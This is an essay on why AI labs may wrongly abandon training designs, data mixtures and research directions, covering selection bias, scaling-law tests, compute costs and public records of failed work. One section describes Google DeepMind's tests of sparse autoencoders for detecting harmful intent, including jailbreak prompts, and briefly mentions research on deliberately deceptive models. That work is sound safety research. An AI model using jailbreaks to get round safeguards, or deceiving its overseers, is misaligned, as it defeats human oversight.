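A learner who watches other people's trials may overrate an option, which is the opposite error from giving up on it after a single bad result. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) examines this error in managers and others who study existing companies. Their view suffers from survivorship bias, which books and the business press make worse by concentrating on successful companies. Risky practices can therefore seem to improve performance even if, on average, they have no effect.

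For example, out of 200 firms, 100 might follow a cautious strategy and earn 5 each. The other 100 gamble. Half of them earn 25 and half lose 15, so they also average 5. If the losing firms close, an observer will see cautious firms earning 5 and risky ones earning 25, and may well advise everyone to gamble.

Krakovsky (2004), who explained this research for Stanford's business school, reported that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that anyone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also examined failures, they replied that they were interested in success.

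*Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2020) shows how the two opposite errors can arise in the same setting. Firms decide one after another whether to adopt a project, and each looks at the results of earlier adopters. To put numbers on the model, suppose firms initially think there is a 60% chance that the project is good. A good project has a two-in-three chance of success, and a bad one has a one-in-three chance. A success earns 1 and a failure loses 1.

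The first firm adopts because it expects a small profit. Once failures outnumber successes by one, the next firm declines. Because that firm produces no new result, every later firm declines too. In a second case, every success becomes public but only one failure in four does, and firms treat the results they see as the whole record.

| What later firms see | Chance that firms drop a good project for ever | Chance that firms drop a bad project for ever |
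|---|---|---|
| All results | 50% | 100% |
| All successes, one failure in four | 12.5% | 50% |

When every firm sees every outcome, the only lasting error is to abandon a good project after early bad luck. Hiding most failures makes that error much rarer, but firms then keep adopting a bad project forever in half of all cases. With these numbers, they can do so only if a success is more than twice as likely as a failure to become public. Firms that understood how outcomes are reported would treat silence about an earlier adopter as a sign that the adopter had probably failed.

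Within the same organisation, an engineer who saw a training method fail once will therefore tend to underrate it, while a colleague who knows it only from announcements of successful models will tend to overrate it.

### When it is right to stop

Stopping can be the right decision even if it leaves the learner with a biased belief. Trials take money and time, and a learner who kept testing every disappointing option would end up with accurate beliefs but poor results. Denrell and March accepted this, noting that people who learn more slowly or less precisely are less likely to reject a good option too early but more likely to stay with a bad one.

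A careful learner can also allow for luck. In a simple example, the true values of a large set of options average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a single trial of each adds noise of the same size. A Bayesian learner, who combines each result with prior knowledge of the whole set, halves it, so a result of -2 leads to an estimate of -1. The options that learners drop after a negative result are truly worth -0.56 on average, which matches the average Bayesian estimate. Taking the results at face value would give an average of -1.13, twice as bad. But one in four of the dropped options is truly worth more than 0, and even the Bayesian learner can't tell which without another trial.

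Denrell proves that Bayesian beliefs stay correct on average no matter how the learner decides how many trials to make, provided that the prior knowledge was right. But most individual learners can still end up too pessimistic. He simulated Bayesian learners who made two trials, then ten more if their estimate was positive or one more if it was negative. Half of the options were worth less than 0, but 53% of learners ended with a negative estimate, and 58% did when the noise variance was five times as large. Negative estimates are based on fewer trials, so they are more common but less extreme, and a smaller number of strongly positive estimates keeps the average correct.

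Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out when a decision-maker, such as a lender, should stop accepting applicants from a group whose success rate is unknown. The lender observes outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Suppose a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default costs 0.7, so the lender breaks even if 70% of borrowers repay. If it starts out considering every repayment rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it expects to lose 0.2 on the first loan.

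The lender should make the loan anyway if it cares enough about the future. If each loan counts for 1% less than the one before, a lender who continues until the first default can expect to gain about 0.43 in total. A bad group will usually default early and cost little, while a good group may bring a long run of profitable loans.

Wei (2021) proved in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* that the best policy accepts applicants as long as the estimated success rate stays above a threshold. The threshold starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. Early on, one more outcome may change many later decisions, so observing it is worth some expected loss. After hundreds of outcomes, there is little left to learn. Wei also characterised how fast the threshold rises and extended the policy to applicants with different features.

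Under this policy, stopping is final because a lender that makes no loans learns nothing that could change its decision. A run of bad luck can therefore lead it to reject a good group permanently, even though it followed the best possible policy. For a decision-maker who cares only about the average reward over an endless future, however, the losses from learning are negligible, and the best policy always leaves some chance of accepting another applicant.

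People can stop trying alternatives too soon. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, by Larcom, Rauch and Willems, examines a London Underground strike that forced many commuters to try new routes. Some kept their new route after the strike, and the paper concludes that a significant fraction of commuters had not been using the best one. The effect was stronger where the Underground map is more distorted. The paper also judges that the time and effort of searching alone were unlikely to explain why commuters had not found better routes by themselves. They made the same journey repeatedly and could have tried an alternative on any morning, at the risk of losing a few minutes. A second attempt at a large training run would be far more expensive, so a lab has a better reason to stop early, but it also has fewer chances to find out that it was wrong.

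### How well the models fit an AI lab

Labs meet the main condition for the hot stove effect whenever a disappointing result leads them to spend less on an option. The effect should be strongest where trials are few and noisy. A lab can repeat a small experiment many times, but it may attempt a full-size run with a new design only once.

The tendency to undervalue abandoned ideas does not arise when a lab stops for reasons unrelated to the result. A team that loses its chips to a more urgent project may know very little about its idea, but it has no particular reason to underrate it. But people may later misremember the idea as one that failed. A record of why the work ended would prevent that mistake, though it could not supply the missing result.

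Unlike the learners in Denrell's model, who know only what their own trials have shown them, AI researchers can also reason from theory. They may understand why a run failed and see that a different setting would have avoided the problem, or have good reason to expect that no setting would help. They can also read about other labs' work and learn from staff who join from elsewhere. Any of these sources can correct an underestimate without another trial. However, much of the news from other labs is about successful models, so a lab that relies on it may replace excessive pessimism with the optimism that Denrell found among people who study surviving firms.

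A lab can still learn about a model version it cancelled by observing a similar one. Experience with GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, may teach the lab something about the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab that abandons a whole approach has no such similar model to observe.

The models also assume that an option's value stays the same. In AI, a method that was useless on small models may work well on larger ones, or become affordable when chips improve. A lab that was right to drop an idea can therefore be wrong about it three years later, even if its original results were not unlucky. Wei's rising threshold does not account for this, because it gives old outcomes the same weight as recent ones as evidence about the next case. If values change, old evidence becomes less reliable and the lab has a reason to try again.

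Wei's advice to start leniently also depends on how much harm a failure does. A failed experiment wastes some computing time, which a lab can weigh against what it hopes to learn. A dangerous release could do damage that no later profit would make up for, much of it to people outside the lab. Wei's model also gives every rejection a value of zero, because nobody can observe what the rejected case would have brought. It therefore leaves out all the benefit lost when a lab withholds a useful and harmless AI model.

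## Training runs and architectures dropped after small tests

Labs use small-scale tests to settle most design questions, such as which mixture of text to train on or how to arrange a model's layers, because a full-size training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They drop nearly all the candidates without learning how well those would have done at full size. Checking whether a lab was wrong to drop a design may require another full-size run.

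### How a small test predicts a large run

The simplest method is to train every candidate at one small size and assume that the order will hold at full size. Alternatively, a lab can train each candidate at several small sizes and extend the trend. The trend usually follows a *scaling law*, an equation relating the computing power used in training, C, to the model's loss, L, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

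L(C) = A × C^(−α) + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, A sets how much loss there is to remove, and α determines how quickly extra compute removes it.

Suppose A is 1.0 and E is 2.0 for one data mixture, A is 1.2 and E is 1.9 for another, and α is 0.1 for both.

| Compute (smallest test = 1) | Loss, first mixture | Loss, second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 |
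| 100 | 2.631 | 2.657 |
| 1,024 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.378 |

A lab that tests only at the smallest size will drop the second mixture, which is better for a run 10,000 times as large. If it also tests at size 100, it will see the gap shrink from 0.100 to 0.026 and may guess that the curves will cross. But random variation between runs can easily hide a change that small.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model built from scratch, describes this process in unusual detail. Researchers train each candidate on a "ladder" of model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for any one piece of text). Larger models also train on proportionally more text, so the largest takes about 9,500 times as much compute as the smallest. The team then calculates the candidate's efficiency gain by dividing the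 compute the current design would need to reach the candidate's loss by the compute the candidate used. A gain of 1.3 means the current design would need 30% more compute.

Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows, so it wants evidence at several scales before it accepts a change. An accepted change becomes part of the design that later candidates must beat. A mistaken rejection is therefore more serious, because the team will test every later idea without the rejected one, including any that might have worked well only in combination with it.

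### How much compute goes to experiments

AI companies spend less than half of their research and development computing budgets on final training runs, the ones that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the shares for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

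| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Small-scale tests are only part of the remainder. Companies also spend it on basic research, generating training data and models that they never release. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

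The OpenAI figure depends on documents the company showed investors in September 2024. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. The research group Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Assuming one year or three would change the share for final runs only to about 12% or 8%, respectively. MiniMax's share is less certain, because about 40% of its estimated final training cost comes from a single video model.

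These estimates are old for this industry, and the split between experiments and final runs may have changed as budgets grew. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion, and later reported that the company had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026.

### Studies that trained the losers too

A lab can spend heavily on experiments, choose a data mixture that produces a good model, and still not know whether a rejected mixture would have produced a better one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier researchers had validated such choices "without observing the counterfactual outcome". The team, based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore trained every candidate at the study's largest model size, including those a lab would have dropped.

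The researchers trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. A recipe is a choice of text sources and filters, and a seed sets the model's starting values and the order in which it reads the text. The largest models trained on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, the researchers checked whether the recipe that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. They judged the large models by their average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests across all three seeds.

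Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, while guessing would be right in 50%. Each of these small runs uses about 2% as much compute as a run with 1 billion parameters, so testing all 25 recipes takes about half as much compute as training one of them at the larger size.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none led to better choices for the same compute. This was disappointing because only a method that follows the trend can predict that one recipe will overtake another. They inferred from the 80% figure that relatively few recipes change places, although the trends they plotted crossed often. Real crossings are hard to tell from noise, because accuracy on most tests can vary between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

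The 80% is an average over tests that differ greatly. Tiny models were enough to predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ even models close to full size did little better than chance. Small models were also useless for choosing recipes for two coding tests when the researchers counted correct answers, because the models got almost none right. When the researchers instead recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, about 80% of the choices were right. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests. How often a lab wrongly rejects a recipe therefore depends partly on what it measures.

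A 20% error rate is also less harmful than it sounds, because most of the mistakes are between recipes of similar quality. If scores follow a bell curve at both sizes, 80% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between small and large results. The average gap between two recipes is then less than half as large in the pairs the test ranks wrongly as in the pairs it ranks correctly. A lab that picks the recipe with the best small-scale score out of 25 would get, on average, 81% of the improvement that the true best offers over a typical recipe.

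*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a source of error in how researchers usually compare datasets using small models. Researchers train every small model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but a large lab tunes the settings of its final run to the data it has chosen. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Wang and colleagues compared a well-known dataset with a version from which its makers had removed more duplicates. The original did better at one common learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the result.

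Wang and colleagues explain this by looking at how a single training step changes the loss. One part of the change is proportional to the learning rate and depends on how closely the training data resemble the test data. The other part grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking, but it almost disappears at very low learning rates. They tested this on 23 recipes, using small models with 125 million parameters and separately tuned large models with 1 billion. When they cut the small models' learning rate to one-thirtieth of a standard value, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95. By the same bell-curve calculation, that corresponds to about 90% of pairs ranked correctly. This figure is not directly comparable with DataDecide's 80%, because Wang and colleagues ranked recipes by loss rather than test accuracy.

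Both studies stopped at about 1 billion parameters. Microsoft AI has reported a reversal at a much larger size, in an earlier generation of its models. It compared a data mixture rich in science and technology with one that was about half code. In models with 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture did better on held-out science text. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens and changing nothing else. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training and finished ahead, even on science.

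The researchers traced the likely cause to two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. This text probably helped a small model a great deal, while a larger one soon learned everything in it. If Microsoft AI had trained only the mixture that did best on science in its small tests, it would have obtained a reasonable model and no sign of a mistake. It now looks at both a mixture's results and how they change with model size. In a later search, the best mixture stayed the same when the team trained the finalists with 2.8 times as much compute.

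The results of small tests can also hold at larger scale. *DecoupleMix* (2026) describes a search, using runs of 2.5 billion tokens, for the best data mixture for models that process both images and text. The researchers then used the winning mixture unchanged in a model with 32 billion parameters, which beat a baseline with the same budget by 1.2 points on average and led on 13 of 16 tests. This is good evidence that the chosen mixture was better than the baseline, but it doesn't show whether a mixture dropped during the search would have done better still.

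Other work from 2026 uses DataDecide to look for better prediction methods. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses DataDecide's measure of correct pairwise choices to test ways of ranking recipes without running any of the final tests on the small models. *Meta Models* (2026) trains a prediction program on the full histories of 680 training runs and tests it on 100 runs at the two largest sizes. Its forecasts for models with 1 billion parameters were 2.44 percentage points too low on average. Such forecasts could still be used to pick the better recipe if they were too low by the same amount for every recipe.

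### What it would cost to train losers

A lab can't assume that DataDecide's error rate applies to its own decisions. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters in DataDecide increases compute about 50-fold, compared with 9,500-fold on Microsoft AI's ladder. To learn its own error rate, a lab has to train some of the candidates it rejected.

Suppose it makes 100 choices between two candidates and is right in 80% of them. It drops the better candidate 20 times, and if it trains only the winners at full size it sees none of those mistakes. It could instead pick 16 of the 100 losers at random and train those too. Since the winning choices usually all end up in one model, this would mean training that model 16 more times, each time with one decision reversed. The standard error of the estimated error rate would be

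√(0.2 × 0.8 / 16) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. A true rate of 20% would usually produce an estimate somewhere between 0 and 40%. That is enough to tell a fairly reliable testing process from one that does no better than a coin toss, but not to tell a 20% error rate from a 10% one. Halving the standard error would take 64 runs. The choice of losers must be random, for the same reason that a lender who wants to check its standards might accept a few applicants at random. If staff chose the losers they had always liked, the lab would probably find too many mistakes.

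The cost depends almost entirely on the size of the model. The usual estimate is that a training run takes six calculations per active parameter per token. The table converts this into dollars using Denain and Wu's method, assuming that chips run at 25% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, both within Denain and Wu's ranges. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instead assumes 60,000 chips running for 120 days, which is within Epoch AI's estimates for that run. The second row is a model from Marin, an open research project.

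| Model | Calculations | One loser | Sixteen losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide's largest, 1 billion parameters | 7 × 10^20 | $1,600 | $25,000 |
| Marin, 16 billion active parameters | 1 × 10^23 | $220,000 | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft AI's test of two mixtures, 23 billion active | 2.8 × 10^24 | $6 million | $100 million |
| Base model of MAI-Thinking-1, 35 billion active | 6.2 × 10^24 | $14 million | $225 million |
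| GPT-4.5 | Not used | $350 million | $5.5 billion |

Actual compute use can be much higher than estimated, especially for small runs. The same method gives about 100,000 chip-hours for the whole DataDecide suite, but Magnusson and colleagues report about 820,000.

Sixteen extra runs the size of GPT-4.5 would have cost more than OpenAI's entire R&D compute budget for 2024, so no lab could sensibly measure its error rate that way. One extra run for an important decision looks affordable at Microsoft AI's scale, and the company did pay for one. A lab could also train its 16 rejected options at a tenth of the full compute, which would use as much compute as 1.6 full runs. This would reveal any reversals that happen up to that size but miss later ones. In the first table, for example, the better mixture would still look worse at 1,000 times the smallest test. Stopping a full-size run early carries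 a similar risk. If Microsoft AI had compared its two large models a quarter of the way through training, it would have concluded that its mistaken choice was right.

### Architectures and the hardware lottery

Architectures are harder to compare than data mixtures, because a new one needs its own settings and often its own software. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared the Transformer, which most language models use, with nine other designs at different sizes, including Performers and MLP-Mixers. The best design changed with scale. The models were small by today's standards, but Microsoft AI's more recent experience with data suggests that such reversals also happen in larger models.

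A design can also lose for reasons that have little to do with its merits. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) introduced the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker used examples from early computer science to argue that these lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Specialised chips make it more expensive to try anything they were not built for.

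Microsoft AI's model alternates ordinary layers with layers made up of many "experts", of which only a few work on any given token. In its report, the company compared this with a more common layout that has experts in every layer, including one that works on every token. The alternative was slightly better when measured by the number of calculations, with an efficiency gain of 1.03. But its gain was only 0.82 when measured by training time on the company's own systems, which means that the company's layout could reach the same loss in 18% less time. Microsoft AI kept its layout, which was sensible because it has to pay for that time. The alternative could still turn out faster on different chips, or after more work on its software. The company counts calculations for most comparisons, because established designs have had so many software improvements that newer ones can look worse than they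 are when measured by time.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. The paper warns that chips built for Transformers might lead researchers to neglect this approach even if it would be better in the long run, but it does not measure what the industry has lost as a result, if anything.

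Some older designs have done well in retests. In 2021, Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, with more modern methods. Its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test rose from about 76% to 80.4% with no change to the architecture. Two years later, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, as much training compute as the Transformers that had largely replaced them in image research, and the two performed about equally well. Part of the Transformers' apparent advantage had come from better training and more compute.

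These two cases can't show how often a discarded design is worth retesting. Researchers probably retest the old designs they find most promising, and a retest that confirms an old failure is less likely to be published. New methods can also benefit from unfair comparisons. Researchers at Marin compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, and found that realistic speedups were much smaller than claimed. If researchers tune their new method more carefully than the old one they compare it with, a lab may drop a good old method for one that is hardly better.

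### Public records of failed work

Developers don't publish most of the designs they reject, but a few have released records of work that failed. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Its engineers had recorded hardware failures, sudden rises in the loss and dozens of restarts. The logbook is useful to anyone trying to keep a large run going, but it contains much less about the designs Meta might have trained instead.

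The Chinese company DeepSeek included a short section on unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It had tried grading each step of the model's reasoning, as well as Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring many possible continuations that had worked well in board games. DeepSeek explained the difficulties it met and cautioned that its failure did not prove that the approaches could not work. This caution matters because readers who treat a respected lab's single failure as final will not produce the results that could correct that conclusion, an example of the hot stove effect.

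*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin as an open lab that aims to share the whole scientific process behind a model, including its experiments and training logs. Marin gives each experiment its own public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and says that its records include failed experiments. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these pages to the data and gives a one-line conclusion for each. In one comparison of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, the one from Meta's Llama 3 was best. Readers can look up what the team tested and repeat the comparison at another scale.

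In spring 2026 Marin also published a forecast of the loss for a large run before starting it. The team predicted 2.252, and the finished model did slightly better (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Publishing the forecast first meant that nobody could adjust it to fit the result. The forecast covered only the design Marin had chosen, so it is indirect evidence about the rejected ones. A long series of such forecasts would show how large the errors usually are. If the errors were typically larger than the predicted difference between two designs, the lab would have little basis for confidently dropping either.

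Competing companies have a strong reason not to publish this much. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost, and a list of what failed would save a competitor money in the same way. The independent evaluator METR ran into this obstacle when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

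OpenAI has published one record that it used to keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released measurements of how well 13 of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text, and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The measurements cover only models that OpenAI chose to train in full, so they can't show how many better candidates it dropped.

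### Whether AI-run experiments will solve the problem

AI systems now do a growing share of this research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main findings that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. If AI agents can run experiments cheaply, labs might hope to stop dropping good ideas by mistake.

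Agents could remove some causes of error. They can tune the settings separately for each candidate, which is tedious for people, and repeat a noisy test with several seeds. They can also write fast software for an unfamiliar architecture, so that it doesn't lose a comparison only because nobody has optimised it. An agent's code, settings and results already exist as files, so keeping a record of every discarded experiment takes little extra work.

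But running more small tests does not by itself make each one predict full-size results better. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, if the correlation between small and large results stays at 0.81, a lab choosing among 25 candidates picks one that is on average 1.59 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, while the true best is 1.97 better. With 1,000 candidates, the pick is 2.62 better and the true best 3.24. The lab gets a much better model, but it falls further short of the best one it tested, by 0.62 standard deviations instead of 0.38. The lab could not detect the larger shortfall, because it would see only the improvement.

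Full-size runs could reveal such mistakes, but they need chips, which cheaper research labour does not supply. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the observed doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI-run research, but still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Progress may also depend on methods that work only at large scale, which agents restricted to small tests would repeatedly reject. Davidson acknowledges that METR's failure to find bottlenecks is evidence against this, though outsiders cannot examine most of what METR relied on.

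Falling training costs may do more than additional small tests to help a lab check its past decisions. As methods improve, the lab can afford to train candidates it rejected a few years earlier at what was then its largest size, and so learn whether it chose well. But by then its newest models will be larger, and it will again have tested the rejected candidates for those only at small sizes.

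## Research directions given up or avoided

A lab may stop pursuing an idea because it got poor results, because it has no staff or chips to spare, or because it considers the idea dangerous. In each case, outsiders see no further publications on the subject, but the reason affects what they should conclude about the idea. Poor results are evidence that it doesn't work, while a shortage of staff or chips shows only that the lab thought other work was more urgent. A refusal on safety grounds may suggest that the idea would work, because a lab has little reason to refuse a technique it considers useless.

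OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it more, but that it gave priority to more urgent work on AI that improves itself and on automating alignment research. Two days later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Its models had evidently become very good at mathematics anyway, so a research direction can advance a long way without being a priority.

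A lab can also postpone an idea for one reason and later abandon it for another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, worked on AI alignment long before the large labs did. MIRI (2017) recalled that in 2015 it had wanted to run several research programmes at once but was waiting until it could support a larger team. It started new programmes in 2017, and at least one drew heavily on ideas that MIRI's director, Nate Soares, had been considering in 2015. By the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded that the effort had largely failed.

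### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published an unusually full account of why it moved away from a research direction. The direction was sparse autoencoders, a method for finding readable features inside a language model. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely has a meaning that people can recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

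x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the direction the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and f values that are almost all zero. Researchers hoped each feature would then correspond to a single concept. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling the method to larger models as one of its two main goals.

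Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against one. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported on a more practical test, based on the idea that good features should help with a task people already cared about. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

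The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Because a probe uses every activation, it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 examples and ran the main test on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data.

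The linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse too, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

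The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers then removed. Removing these differences made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since the linear probe might otherwise have relied on them and failed on new data.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified changing course. But other groups had similarly disappointing results using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information, and few studies showed autoencoders beating simpler methods on realistic tasks. The team therefore made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to comparing models with one another, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason in writing. It kept using autoencoders to investigate puzzling behaviour and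 said it might resume the basic research if someone found a promising way to fix their faults.

Other research has mostly supported this decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, and that simple methods could match most of the insights autoencoders gave into the data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a summary by the two lead authors, called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. The paper is not fully independent of the Google DeepMind study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) returned to the problem that nobody knows the true features, and tested trained autoencoders against random baselines.

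In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga disagrees with the more pessimistic conclusions about the method. One paper found that the usual process for finding and labelling features seemed to work just as well on untrained models as on trained ones. agarriga attributes this result to the labelling step, in which an AI system writes a description of each feature, and expects that step to improve. agarriga also describes Google DeepMind's announcement as the point when opinion in the field turned, and says the team stopped working on autoencoders, although Smith and colleagues had written that they were not committing to giving up on them. Researchers who remember only that a leading lab quit may drop the method without testing it themselves.

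### A failed idea or a failed attempt

Smith and colleagues warned that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in autoencoders from fixable ones. The more often sound ideas fail, the less a failure counts against an idea.

| Chance that one attempt at a sound idea works | Chance the idea is sound after one failure | After three independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
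| 20% | 44% | 34% |

A failed attempt is nearly conclusive when the task is routine but changes little when it is difficult. The last column is also valid only if the attempts fail for separate reasons. If three teams train their autoencoders in the same faulty way, we learn little more from their three failures than from one. The negative results on autoencoders cover several tasks and teams, but the methods overlap, so these results probably deserve less weight than the same number of independent ones.

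A well-designed experiment can narrow down what failed. The linear probe's success shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect harmful intent, so the result counts against autoencoders and not against reading activations in general. The improvement from chat data shows that part of the problem was fixable. The cause of the rest is unclear. The autoencoder may have missed the concept, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the autoencoder could have been working as intended. These results are good evidence against the hope that autoencoders would soon make models easy to understand, but weak evidence that autoencoders have no specialised uses.

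### MIRI's undisclosed research

Outsiders could not analyse the failure of MIRI's programmes in this way, because MIRI did not publish the details. MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, partly because it was concerned that they could also help people build dangerous AI.

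MIRI did describe the work in general terms. It wanted a new foundation for optimisation, the process by which AI systems improve, that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It also sought forms of reasoning that people could inspect, and it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. It aimed to clear up basic confusions about alignment, not to build a competitive product. It acknowledged that its evidence of progress so far was mostly abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

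MIRI's public statements in this period were optimistic. In 2018 it wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and its *2018 in review* (2019) said research had "continued apace". In December 2020 MIRI announced that the effort had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as the main focus.

From this, outsiders could learn that a committed team had worked on a broad aim for about three years, that the insiders had been too optimistic at first, and that the team's leaders no longer believed in the aim. They could not learn which designs MIRI had tried, where those designs failed, or whether the leaders thought the approach was mistaken or just too slow for the time they thought was left. Anyone who now looks for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent may be repeating MIRI's mistakes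 without knowing it.

Secrecy may still have been the right choice. Withholding a result is also a decision against doing something, and it could have prevented harm or guarded against a danger that did not exist. The programme's failure does not show which, because research that misses its goal can still produce something useful for another purpose. Only people who have read the results can judge how dangerous they were, and even they would have to guess what readers would have done with them.

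### Why labs leave safety research unpublished

Large AI labs also keep some safety research internal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. That year, an AI safety researcher asked lab staff about their experience with publishing. A former OpenAI policy researcher replied that approval had come to involve more steps and that it was harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former technical employee, however, said that OpenAI's Superalignment team had been mostly free to publish before the company disbanded it. Two Anthropic researchers said the company was generally willing to publish safety work, but that the effort of writing it up was a limit.

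The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

There are several plausible reasons for holding work back:

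- **Time.** A result good enough to guide colleagues may need months of further work before it is ready for publication, and a small or negative result may not seem worth that effort.

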